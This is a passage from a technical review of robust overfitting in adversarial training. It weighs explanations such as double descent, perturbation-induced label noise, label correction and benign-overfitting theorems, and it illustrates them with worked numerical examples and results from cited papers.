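Regularisation is a stronger candidate. Hassani and Javanmard study the exact minimum of the adversarial training loss with no added penalty. The deep networks were trained with weight decay for a fixed number of epochs, and early stopping kept the best ones even further from that minimum. Adversarial training also imposes its own penalty. In *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analyses a linear model trained by SGD on a stream of fresh examples. The model's error evolves, up to constant factors, like that of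 ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both adjust during training. If training converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression.

The random features model also had that built-in penalty, and large models still did worse. Sabelli's result comes from training on a stream of fresh examples, with no training set to fit exactly, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would be strong enough on a fixed training set. Regularisation can't fully explain the results for deep networks either, because wider networks in the width sweep did better even at the end of training, long after the best stopping point.

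The task also matters, because any steepness adds to the squared error in regression but does no harm in classification at inputs far enough from the decision boundary. A shift of 8/255 also rarely changes what a photograph shows, whereas the stronger attacks on random features substantially change the right answer.

Deep networks may also not yet be large enough for the harm to show. If each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values counted as a dimension, the law of robustness would require about 150 million parameters to fit noise in 50,000 images smoothly. A Wide ResNet-28-10 has about 36 million, and doubling its width brings it to roughly the required number. This estimate is rough because images probably have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, in which case these networks would already be well past the requirement.

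### Preferences for simple solutions

Double descent explains only why test error can fall again as a model grows past the size at which it just fits its data. Wilson argues that even this needs no new theory of generalisation, and notes that physicists had described the effect by 1989.

Wilson's running example is a very high-order polynomial, trained with a penalty that gets stronger for higher powers of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the trained model is a straight line. If the data are more complicated, it uses as many higher powers as the fit requires. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias. Training favours the simpler functions among those that fit the data, without ruling any out.

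Large neural networks have no such explicit penalty, so something else must favour some of the many solutions that fit the data over others. Some of these solutions are flat, meaning that the weights can change a lot without raising the loss. Wilson argues that flat solutions take up a larger share of the space as the number of parameters grows, so training is more likely to find one. Flat solutions also tend to be compressible. In his examples, a ResNet-18 and a linear model, the loss curves sharply in more directions as the model grows towards the interpolation threshold, then in fewer directions beyond it, where test error also falls.

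He connects this to a bound that holds for any loss between 0 and 1. Leaving out a small confidence term, it says

test error ≤ training error + √(K ln 2 / 2n)

where K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network, given its architecture. The size of the network doesn't appear, so a huge network that compresses well can have a strong guarantee. Wilson cites a related bound which guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

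The bound applies unchanged to adversarial training, because robust error is also a loss between 0 and 1. Its complexity term does not include ε, so for any one network, the bound on the gap is the same for attacked images as for clean ones. It could explain the wider robust gap only if adversarially trained networks were harder to compress.

We can roughly estimate how much harder by working backwards from an observed gap. The network that Yin and colleagues cite had a robust generalisation gap of 49 points. With 50,000 examples, the bound permits such a gap only if K is at least about 35,000 bits, or a little over four kilobytes. That is very little for a network with millions of weights, so the bound permits the observed gap but doesn't predict it. Comparing the compressed sizes of standard and adversarially trained networks would be a useful test.

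A preference for simplicity also doesn't guarantee robustness. A classifier that adds up all 3,072 input values with equal weight is about as simple as a classifier can be, yet an ℓ∞ attacker can shift its sum by 3,072ε by changing each value by ε. Adversarial training penalises such a solution at the training points, but the compressibility argument doesn't show that the simplest network that withstands the attack there will also withstand it at other points.

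Wilson also argues that the optimiser has little to do with good generalisation. He cites experiments in which full-batch gradient descent, and even guessing weights at random until the loss was low, found networks that generalised comparably well. This argument is hard to extend to adversarial training, where the learning rate and the optimiser strongly affect robust overfitting. The timing doesn't fit well either, because a preference among solutions matters most once many of them fit the data, but robust overfitting starts while robust training error is still falling. Soft preferences may well explain why a wider adversarially trained network ends up more robust than a narrow one, but not why both were more robust halfway through training than at the end.

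## Is robust overfitting the first part of a longer double descent?

Rice and colleagues ended their main run after 200 epochs, with robust test error still far above its lowest point. Under standard training, test error sometimes rises for a long time and then falls again. If robust test error would also fall again with more adversarial training, robust overfitting is the middle of a longer curve, and double descent might explain it.

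### Training time as a form of complexity

Effective model complexity is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit, so it depends on how much training error counts as a fit. Nakkiran and colleagues allowed 10%, and admit that they have no principled way to choose this tolerance. Suppose that a network can fit 30,000 images after 100 epochs and 80,000 after 1,000. When trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it rises past the interpolation threshold somewhere between 100 and 1,000 epochs. Rademacher complexity can't describe this change, because it depends on the class of functions and not on how long training lasts.

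"Deep Double Descent" hypothesises that when effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, anything that increases it will reduce test error. When the two are close, an increase may lower or raise test error.

Longer training raised robust test error in networks of every width, but this contradicts the hypothesis only if those networks were already well past the threshold. Some adversarially trained networks are not. The ReLU network that Singla and colleagues trained still mislabelled 17.5% of its attacked training images at the end of training, which is above the 10% tolerance, so it could be in the range where the hypothesis allows test error to rise.

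This defence is a little too easy to make, because Nakkiran and colleagues don't specify how wide the range is. Almost any rise that has not yet reversed could fall inside it. Longer training runs are a better test of whether the rise reverses.

### Epoch-wise double descent under standard training

Nakkiran and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random wrong ones, then trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths for 4,000 epochs. In small networks, test error fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training data by the end, it fell and then rose. In large networks it fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent.

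Noisy labels seem to be important for double descent. In its image and translation experiments, "Deep Double Descent" found epoch-wise double descent only after adding label noise of 10% or more, and never in the settings without added noise where it checked. Double descent over model size sometimes appeared with the original labels. It also appeared in the robust test error of adversarially trained networks with no added noise, which was an early hint that an attack might have a similar effect to noisy labels.

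*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) similarly reports that small convolutional networks trained with 20% label noise showed a second descent within 4,000 epochs only if they were wide enough to fit the training set. In those networks, the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input also rose and then fell. If the same happened under adversarial training, a long enough run might recover some robustness.

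It is not obvious why test error should fall again, because a network that has memorised wrong labels would have to keep fitting them while its predictions on other inputs improved. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) avoid this problem in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* by arguing that a network learns different features at different speeds, and that each feature has its own bias–variance trade-off.

Their simplest case is linear regression with many more examples than parameters. Let p be the fraction of a feature's weight that gradient descent has learned so far. Apart from noise that no model can predict, the feature contributes about

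b(1 − p)² + vp²

to the test error. The first term is bias, which starts at b and disappears as the model learns the feature. The second is variance, which grows to v as the model also fits noise. Each feature therefore has a U-shaped curve, and the total error is the sum of these curves.

For example, take two features with v = 1. The first has b = 1, the second has b = 4, and the model learns the second a thousand times more slowly. The errors are approximately:

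| Stage of training | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Fast feature half learned | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Fast feature fully learned | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Slow feature 80% learned | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Both fully learned | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total falls, rises, falls again and then rises slightly, although the model never has more parameters than examples. If the step sizes made both curves reach their lowest points together, the total could fall to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, lower than at any point in the original run. Heckel and Yilmaz therefore treat the second descent as a sign of badly matched learning speeds.

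They tested this on networks trained with 20% label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned faster than the others, and giving it a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. (The paper's list of contributions mistakenly swaps the layers.) In a ResNet-18, they removed the double descent by cutting the step size of the last layer and the last two blocks from 0.1 to 0.0001 after a few epochs.

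Heckel and Yilmaz also measured bias and variance during training, but the 2020 version of their paper reports the results inconsistently. According to the appendix text, bias rose and variance had the double-descent shape, but according to the figure's caption, variance rose and bias had that shape. The caption appears to be right, because in the version published in 2021, variance rises with training and bias rises for only part of it. They caution in the notes to their code, MLI-lab's *Early_stopping_double_descent*, that the measurements may be very noisy early in training.

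If the caption is right, training longer is not equivalent to using a larger network. As networks get larger, their bias usually falls, and their variance rises and then falls. Rice and colleagues' doubts about a single measure of complexity therefore apply to standard training too.

### A thousand epochs of adversarial training

Dong and colleagues trained adversarially for much longer than usual to see what follows the rise. They first described the results in *Double Descent in Adversarial Training* (2021) and developed the theory further in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They trained their main network, a Wide ResNet-28-5, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 for 1,000 epochs. They used a constant learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, much as in earlier double descent experiments.

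The robust test error of a large network fell, rose, and had begun to fall again by the end of the run. The error of a medium-sized network fell and then rose, while that of a small network fell steadily. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same three patterns with noisy labels. These patterns are good evidence that robust overfitting can be part of epoch-wise double descent.

The second descent also appeared with a PreActResNet-18 and, later in training, with the older VGG-11. It appeared when the learning rate followed a cosine curve, and when the rate rose for 400 epochs and then fell for 600. It did not appear when the learning rate dropped in steps, the schedule Rice and colleagues used when they discovered robust overfitting.

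Dong and colleagues suggest that the very small learning rate late in training delayed the second descent. Adding up the step sizes, counting one step per epoch, gives a rough estimate of the delay. A fixed rate of 0.1 gives a total of 100 over 1,000 epochs. The stepped schedule used a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 400 and 0.001 for 500, which gives only 14.5. Reaching 100 at the final rate would take another 85,500 epochs. Step sizes are a crude measure of progress, but on this estimate, training with a stepped schedule would in practice end long before the second descent.

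Extending training by ordinary amounts doesn't help either. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that lengthening a stepped learning-rate schedule from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 percentage points. With extra unlabelled images, training for up to 800 epochs brought no benefit.

Even where robust test error falls again, it may not get back to its first minimum. Dong and colleagues say that it "will start to decrease again", but not how low it will get. In the two-feature example, the second minimum was far lower than the first, but if the slow feature's bias started at 0.6 instead of 4, the first minimum would be 1.1 and the second about 1.4. Nakkiran and colleagues found cases under standard training in which the final error was below the first minimum. As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose correcting the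 labels rather than training for longer.

Most users of adversarial training will therefore see only the first fall and the rise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* similarly points out that early stopping and other common practices usually prevent double descent from appearing in standard training. The cause of the rise matters more to the question Rice and colleagues raised than whether the rise eventually reverses.

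### How a perturbation could make a label wrong

Dong and colleagues attribute the rise to label noise, although CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels and adversarial training changes none of them. They concede that perturbations of the usual size are believed not to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but argue that these perturbations still change the probability of each label. For example, a blurry picture might be a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. If an attack makes it look slightly more like a dog, these probabilities change, but the training label remains "cat".

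Suppose the true probabilities for a clean picture are 1 for cat and 0 for dog, and the attack changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. Among 100 pictures like this, about ten should now have the label "dog", but all 100 are still labelled "cat". A 10% distortion therefore amounts to at least 10% label noise on average. For a particular training set of 50,000 images, random variation lowers this minimum to about 9.4%, at 95% probability. That is close to the 10% label noise with which Nakkiran and colleagues observed epoch-wise double descent.

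How much distortion should we expect? For an attack that uses the true label probabilities, Dong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of wrong labels ≥ ε(1 − q)m/(2L) − ε²M/4 − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

q is the data quality, the average probability that a clean training image belongs to its labelled class. L limits how steeply that probability can change near an image, and m and M are the probability's smallest and largest curvature. At small radii, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and is greater for ambiguous images, which have a lower q.

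The theory therefore predicts that robust overfitting should get worse with larger radii and poorer data, and Dong and colleagues report both effects. It also fits the finding by Yu, Han and colleagues that robust overfitting is absent at small radii. At large radii the negative term ε²M/4 dominates and the bound falls, but the actual noise might still increase because this is only a lower bound. The falling bound therefore can't explain why Wang and colleagues saw the effect weaken beyond a radius of about 10/255.

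The experiments on radius and data quality used random or selected sets of 5,000 images, because long adversarial runs take a lot of computation. They also used a different optimiser, Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Smaller training sets are easier to memorise, so these effects may differ in size on the full dataset. Data quality was estimated as the average confidence of ten adversarially trained networks in the correct label. A low-scoring image might be ambiguous to people, or just difficult for this kind of network.

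### Frozen images and corrected labels

In normal adversarial training, the perturbations change as the network trains, so it is hard to tell whether the images or the changing attack cause the overfitting. To separate the two, Dong and colleagues used an already robust network to attack 5,000 training images once, then saved the perturbed images with their original labels. They used standard training to fit a new network to these images for 1,000 epochs. This network overfitted, but one trained the same way on images with fixed Gaussian noise did not.

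This experiment, one of the best in the paper, shows that overfitting can occur without an attack that adapts during training, and that random changes to the pixels are not enough to cause it. But it doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because an attack also makes images harder to classify, and a network may overfit when it has to memorise hard images with correct labels.

If wrong labels cause the rise, better labels should prevent it. To estimate better ones, Dong and colleagues first train a network adversarially in the usual way. A second network then learns from a mixture of the first network's probabilities and the original label:

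new label = λ × softened prediction + (1 − λ) × original label

The softening divides the network's class scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so a T above 1 makes the prediction less confident. Suppose the first network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 under attack, and softening reduces this to 0.6. With λ = 0.8, the new label gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 instead of 1.

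They choose T and λ to make the resulting probabilities as accurate as possible on attacked validation images. An existing method used the same kind of mixture with T fixed at 2 and λ at 0.5. The table compares the two methods on a PreActResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks.

| Data | Original labels, best and final | Fixed mixture, best and final | Tuned mixture, best and final |
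|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4% and 41.4% | 48.8% and 46.3% | 49.1% and 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8% and 19.8% | 25.8% and 23.6% | 26.4% and 26.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2% and 15.4% | 17.9% and 17.2% | 18.3% and 18.4% |

The tuned mixture almost eliminated robust overfitting, and its final networks were more robust than the best ones trained with the original labels. This also held for larger networks. On a Wide ResNet-34-10, the mixture raised final robust accuracy from 46.0% to 53.7%, above the 52.3% that early stopping reached with the original labels. For TRADES, the mixture mainly prevented the late decline and raised the best accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

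So new labels are a useful remedy, though the method requires training two networks. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because the values of T and λ that give accurate probabilities on attacked validation images should improve robustness whatever made the first network overfit. Softer labels also discourage extreme confidence, as ordinary regularisation does. However, the values that gave the most accurate probabilities on CIFAR-10 also best prevented overfitting, which supports the label-noise explanation.

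*Soften to Defend* (2024) also connects robust overfitting to memorised noisy labels and refines the labels during training. Two groups have reached similar remedies, but softer labels would help under several explanations, so this agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Are the labels really wrong?

The explanation requires some uncertainty about the correct label near a training image. If a picture is clearly a cat and stays one under every permitted perturbation, its label probability is 1 for all of them and there is no noise. This is a serious objection because the classes in common image datasets are much further apart than the usual perturbation radius. But individual pictures can still be ambiguous despite this separation, and some of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 are hard even for people to classify.

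The noise bound guarantees no noise when the clean labels are certain, because q is then 1 and the bound's only positive term disappears. Yet Dong and colleagues treat the clean labels as practically certain in their proofs for label correction. The two parts of the theory are compatible if the labels are only nearly certain, but then the minimum noise the bound guarantees is small.

The assumption about curvature is harder to defend. The bound is positive only if m is above zero, which requires the label probability to curve in every direction around an image. Dong and colleagues assume the same of trained networks when they extend the result to realistic attacks. In a ReLU network, the class scores are linear within each small region of the input space. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 3,072 input values, so at least 3,062 independent directions leave all ten scores unchanged within a region.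 The probability has no curvature in those directions, so m is zero and the bound is useless.

The basic idea holds under a weaker assumption. An earlier step of the proof requires only that the label probability has a nonzero slope at the image, so that an attack can lower it, and that its curvature is limited. This is enough to show that some distortion occurs at small radii, but not how much.

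The network's probabilities may also differ from the true ones. An attacker lowers the network's confidence in the correct label, but this need not make the image more ambiguous to a person. Dong and colleagues prove that a trained network's probabilities are close to the true ones if many training images lie near one another. If each small region contains only one image, their bound on the error for ten classes is at least 4.3 at 95% probability, which is uninformative because the total variation distance can never exceed 1. For images that are far apart, the theorem therefore doesn't show that fooling the network changes the true probabilities.

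Nakkiran and colleagues suggest a way to keep the double-descent explanation without relying on wrong labels. They treat label noise as a proxy for any mismatch between the data and the functions a model can easily learn. A network would behave the same way if the random labels were replaced by labels that follow a complicated but perfectly predictable rule it can't discover. Adversarial training may be hard in this sense. Even if a correct robust classifier exists and every label is right, the network may still have to memorise many images because it can't find the rule that covers them.

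On either version, the rise in robust test error is close to classical overfitting. The network first learns patterns that generalise and then fits examples in ways that don't, so variance grows. Double descent adds the claim that the error later falls again. Classical theory gave no reason to expect so much noise, or apparent noise, in a dataset whose labels are mostly correct.

*NoiLIn* (2021) challenges the idea that label noise causes robust overfitting. Its method gives wrong labels to a random set of training images, redrawn each epoch, and increases the share of mislabelled images once robust overfitting begins. *NoiLIn* reports that this added noise reduces robust overfitting rather than worsening it, and can improve robustness, especially at larger radii, but acknowledges that its explanation of the benefit is only intuitive.

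The difference may depend on whether the network can memorise the noise. Nakkiran and colleagues kept the same wrong labels for the whole run, so a network could eventually learn each one. If every image instead has a 10% chance of a wrong label in each epoch, its average label over many epochs is 90% the original class and 10% spread over the other nine, much like the softened labels Dong and colleagues construct. Under this interpretation, fresh noise partly corrects the excessive certainty of the original labels, while the same share of fixed wrong labels should make robust overfitting worse.

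## Can a model fit its training data perfectly and still be robust?

Robust overfitting looks like the result of memorising noise, although standard training often memorises noise without much harm. A network can fit many wrong labels exactly and still classify new images nearly as well as possible, which statisticians call benign overfitting. This is possible because the model can confine the effects of the noise to regions of input space where new inputs rarely fall, but an attacker can search for those regions deliberately.

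### Where a model can put the noise

A classifier that fits wrongly labelled training points can have low clean error and still be easy to attack. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that 10 of 1,000 training points have the wrong label. A classifier could fit every training label and be right everywhere except on a spike of width 0.00001 around each of those ten points. Its clean error would be only 0.01%, but an attacker who can shift an input by up to 0.01 could reach a spike from about 18% of the interval. With 10,000 training points and the same share of wrong labels, there would be 100 spikes, and the attacker could reach one from about 87% of the interval. Clean error need not rise, because the spikes can get narrower as their number grows.

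A model with many inputs can also spread the noise over thousands of directions that have nothing to do with the label. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a linear model that ends up with leftover weights on such directions. Their effect on the output for a new input depends only on their average squared size, but an attacker can align a perturbation with them. For example, with 10,000 irrelevant directions, each with a variance of 1, the irrelevant part of a typical input has length about 100. Only about one unit of that lies along the leftover weights, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An attacker can align a perturbation of length 5 entirely with the weights and so move the output five times as far.

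### Fitting points and fitting balls

When inputs can be perturbed, "fitting the training data" can mean two things. A model fits the training *points* if it returns the training label at every unperturbed input. It fits the training *balls* if it returns that label everywhere within ε of each input, which is the aim of adversarial training. Any model that fits the balls also fits the points, so a theorem about every model that fits the points also applies to models that adversarial training has fitted to the balls. A theorem about one particular model, such as the minimum-norm fit, may not apply to them.

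Fitting the balls rules out narrow spikes, but it can make a wrong label more harmful. The label now fills a whole ball of radius ε, so an attacker can push inputs into it from up to 2ε away from the mislabelled point. On crowded data, balls with opposite labels overlap, and no model can fit them all. In the example with 1,000 points, the ball around each mislabelled point would overlap the balls of about 40 other points, nearly all with the opposite label, so adversarial training would have to leave some labels unfitted. In high dimensions, training inputs are usually much further apart, and this overlap may never occur.

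### Wrong labels within the attacker's reach

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that fitting label noise can make a classifier of any architecture vulnerable to adversarial attack. The proof assumes that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each ball has a reasonable share of the data and contains only one true class, and each training label is flipped independently with a fixed probability. With enough examples, every ball contains a mislabelled training point. A classifier that fits the training data perfectly is wrong at that point, and an attacker can move any other input in the ball to it.

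Suppose 1,000 such balls together hold 90% of the data, split equally among them, 1% of labels are flipped, and the attack radius equals the diameter of a ball. By their formula, about 1.1 million examples are then enough for the robust error to be at least 90%, with 95% probability.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, drop the assumptions about the balls. They prove that for any data in a bounded region, the robust error is at least 25% once the training set is large enough relative to the number of small balls needed to cover the region. The number of balls grows exponentially with dimension. If MNIST images could lie anywhere in pixel space, the number of training examples the theorem requires would have hundreds of digits.

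A better proof can't remove this requirement in general. For points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Paleka and Sanyal show that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples while its robust error goes to zero as d grows. For d = 3,072, the number of input values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. The training points are so far apart that an adversarial perturbation of a new point almost never reaches one.

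Real networks that fit noisy labels are much more vulnerable than this theorem guarantees. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the shape of the wrongly labelled regions causes this. In their illustration, the data lie along a line, and each wrong region is shaped like a T, with a thin stem crossing the line and a wide head just off it. New data almost never land on the stem, but a small step off the line reaches the head.

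The type of label noise also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks to fit a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as networks that fitted the original labels, and more robust than networks that fitted the same share of random wrong labels. People tend to mislabel unusual images, and an attacker has few similar images to start from.

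Adversarial training seems to avoid some of the problem by not fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found several mislabelled MNIST and CIFAR-10 images among the training errors of adversarially trained networks. The networks also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, which Sanyal and colleagues think partly explains the networks' lower clean accuracy.

### Clean error that vanishes while adversarial error grows

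Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study the second place where a model can fit noise, the many unimportant directions. They analyse the minimum-norm fit in linear regression, in a setting where a few directions carry most of the signal and many low-variance directions absorb the noise.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Let T be the total variance of the tail directions, so that the tail part of each training input has squared length of about T. These tail parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the model can fit each noise value separately. Fitting a noise value ξ takes weights of squared length ξ²/T. For n examples with noise variance σ², the total is about nσ²/T. If there are m tail directions of equal variance, then

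- the fitted noise adds about σ²n/m to the squared error on a new clean input, and
- an attack of radius ε adds at least ε²nσ²/T.

With 1,000 examples, a million tail directions, T = 1 and σ² = 1, the first quantity is 0.001. The second is 10 when ε = 0.1, which is a tenth of the length of an input's tail part.

Hao and Zhang prove that, under the standard conditions for benign overfitting, clean error beyond the unavoidable noise goes to zero as n grows, while adversarial error goes to infinity at any fixed attack radius. The theorem requires the noise variance to be well above T/n. Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true weights, so its norm can't exceed theirs, and the error an attack causes can't grow without limit.

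A ridge penalty shortens the weights, but Hao and Zhang give further conditions under which any penalty that keeps adversarial error bounded also makes clean error shrink much more slowly than it does for the unpenalised fit. The main condition is that the variances and the true weights decline slowly from one direction to the next. If either declines quickly, dropping the tail directions keeps both clean and adversarial error low.

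These results concern standard training. Adversarial training would have penalised the long weight vector, so the results are a better explanation of why benign overfitting leaves ordinary models vulnerable than of robust overfitting.

### The largest noise in the ball

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, ask what the best possible interpolating method could achieve. Their answer applies to any model that fits the training points exactly, however it was trained.

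They assume that y = f(x) + ξ, where f is an unknown smooth function, ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the inputs cover a d-dimensional cube fairly evenly. They then look for the minimax error, the smallest error that a method can guarantee for every f of a given smoothness. If β measures the smoothness, the minimax squared error on clean inputs shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2β/(2β+d))

Earlier work had shown that interpolating methods can achieve this rate. Averaging nearby training values gives a good estimate of f, and the method can then fit each noisy training value exactly by changing the estimate only in a tiny neighbourhood around that point, without worsening the clean rate.

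Under attack, the minimax error without interpolation is of order ε² + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for functions with β of at least 1. Interpolation adds a third term:

average over x of E[ max ξᵢ² over training points within ε of x ]

If a training point lies inside the attack ball, the attacker can move the input there. The interpolating curve must pass through that point's noisy value, so its error there equals the noise. If the ball contains several training points, the attacker picks the one with the largest noise. Peng and Yang also construct interpolating methods whose error is of the same order, so the extra term gives the correct order of the error that interpolation adds.

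When the ball contains k training points, their largest squared noise is at most t with probability P(ξ² ≤ t)^k, because all k values must be at most t. The mean of the largest value is therefore the integral of 1 − P(ξ² ≤ t)^k over all positive t. The table compares this mean with the squared noise left after averaging the noise over the same k points, as a non-interpolating method might do.

| Training points in the ball | Mean of the largest squared noise | Squared noise after averaging |
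|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0σ² | 1.0σ² |
| 10 | about 3.8σ² | 0.1σ² |
| 100 | about 7.7σ² | 0.01σ² |

At a fixed radius, a larger training set puts more points in each ball. This makes averaging more accurate, but when a method interpolates, it also gives the attacker more noise values to choose from. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The extra error from interpolation is roughly proportional to the number of points per ball when that number is far below one. Once there is about one point per ball, the error no longer goes to zero. With many points per ball, it grows with the logarithm of their number, and eventually the method does worse than always predicting zero.

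The damage disappears if the method is allowed to miss each training value by up to a large enough constant multiple of σ√(log n). Almost no noise value is larger than that, so the method never has to follow an extreme one. If the tolerance is only a constant multiple of σ, nearly all the damage remains. This supports stopping training before the model has fitted its noisiest examples.

In one-dimensional simulations, Peng and Yang compared a smooth local fit with an interpolating version that achieves the best convergence rate on clean data. In one test with 80 examples and no attack, the smooth fit had a squared error of 0.07 and the interpolating fit 0.09. An attack of radius 0.05 raised the smooth fit's error to 0.16 and the interpolating fit's to 0.83. In another test, with an attack of radius 0.1, increasing the number of examples from 80 to 300 cut the smooth fit's error from 0.19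 to 0.12 but raised the interpolating fit's from 1.23 to 2.25.

They also trained a neural network in the standard way to predict the fuel economy of 300 cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the clean error on other cars rose by 14%, from 0.60 to 0.68, while the adversarial error rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The final adversarial error varied a lot between random splits of the data. With all seven predictors, the adversarial error rose less, as the theory suggests it should, because points in a higher-dimensional space are further apart. But the extra predictors also carried more information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

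Peng and Yang conclude that networks that interpolate their training data cannot achieve optimal robustness, whatever their architecture. This result applies to noisy regression when the attack balls contain training points. The extra error term from interpolation vanishes when the noise level σ is zero, and is close to zero when the balls contain no training points.

### Interpolation without noise

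*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* shows, for Gaussian inputs, that fitting noiseless training data perfectly can make a model less robust. In its regression model, the attacker may move an input only at right angles to the true weights, so the right answer never changes. This differs from the attack on random features, where the true rule itself did badly.

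The error in the fitted weights has two parts. The parallel part is the shortfall along the true weights, and the orthogonal part is weight in directions that should have none. Clean error depends equally on the squares of the two parts, but the attack exploits only the orthogonal part. In the earlier example with twice as many inputs as examples, shrinking the minimum-norm fit by a fifth hardly changes clean error. The squared parallel part rises from 0.25 to 0.36, but the squared orthogonal part falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so robust error against this attack falls from about 0.77 to 0.73 at ε = 0.4. This modest gain comes from no longer fitting the training data perfectly, even though the data contain no noise.

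The regression models used standard training because ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training usually prevents a regression from interpolating. For classification, the proof covers adversarially trained logistic regression. Without a penalty, training leads to the classifier that fits every ball with the largest margin. Adding a ridge penalty gives lower robust error, and early stopping did too in simulations. Fitting every ball is therefore not enough to make a classifier as robust as it could be.

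This is consistent with Hao and Zhang, who find that the minimum-norm fit to noise-free data is robust in the sense that its adversarial error stays bounded. A penalty could still reduce that error.

### When overfitting stays benign under attack

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) studies data drawn from two clouds centred on μ and −μ in d dimensions, with a small share η of wrong labels. It proves that adversarial training fits all the noisy labels, yet clean and robust test error both approach η, which is nearly the best possible on data with that much noise.

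For ℓ2 attacks, the main assumptions are:

- d is at least of order n² log n,
- the length of μ grows faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d, and
- ε stays below a fixed constant and below the margin that separates the training data.

In so many dimensions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the classifier can fit a mislabelled example along that example's own direction with little effect on its other predictions. The signal from μ also grows with d, while the attack does not. In tests with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, robust error fell towards 10% as d increased, as long as μ grew fast enough. When the length of μ was only d^0.2, error eventually rose.

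Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call this result questionable because Chen and colleagues do not show that robust training error is small. This gap seems easy to fill, because Chen and colleagues state that training converges in direction to the classifier with the largest adversarial margin. If that margin is positive, the classifier correctly classifies every training example under every allowed perturbation.

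Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer networks, including some with ReLU activations. Training updates only the first layer, and d must again be at least of order n² log n. Robust training loss goes to zero on the noisy data, and if the attack is weak enough, robust test error comes close to the noise rate.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extend the analysis to a simplified vision transformer. Each input has one patch containing the signal and several patches of random noise, but no label is wrong, so their result is about memorising irrelevant background. If the signal has length s and there are enough examples for its strength relative to the noise, the bounds on clean and robust error are

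clean: e^(−A)  robust: e^(−A(1 − ε/s)²)

where A grows with the dimension and the signal-to-noise ratio. With A = 12, clean error is at most 0.0006%. An attack half as long as the signal cuts the exponent to a quarter, which raises the bound on robust error to 5%. At ε = s, an attacker can erase the signal, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

### What separates the two sets of results

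Hao and Zhang attribute the difference to the low noise in Chen and colleagues' model. Noise matters, but the size of the attack relative to the inputs matters as much. In the rough calculation for linear regression, the attack adds at least ε²nσ²/T, which is the same as

(ε/√T)² · nσ²

The first factor is the squared attack radius divided by the length of an input's tail part. If that ratio is fixed, the damage grows with n. In Chen and colleagues' model, T is about d, which is at least n², while ε stays below a constant, so the expression shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Their task is classification, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows how both results can be true.

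Distance also explains why the other results differ. The results of Sanyal and colleagues and of Peng and Yang require most new inputs to lie within the attack radius of a training point. In Chen and colleagues' model, typical inputs are about √(2d) apart or more, so a fixed attack radius around one does not reach another.

Standard image datasets don't fit either set of assumptions well. For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion but each image has only 3,072 input values, so the theorems on benign overfitting do not apply. If they did, they would predict a robust error close to the small share of wrong labels, but the best networks trained by Rice and colleagues had a robust error of over 40%.

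The negative theorems assume that some training labels are wrong and that the training images are close together. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, and its images are probably too far apart to meet the second assumption. If 50,000 images were spread evenly over a unit cube with k effective dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 would contain about 200 of them for k = 2, but only 0.05 for k = 5. Dong and colleagues argue that perturbations create label noise of their own. If so, the negative results would apply more directly, but the noisy examples would still have to lie within the perturbation radius of new images.

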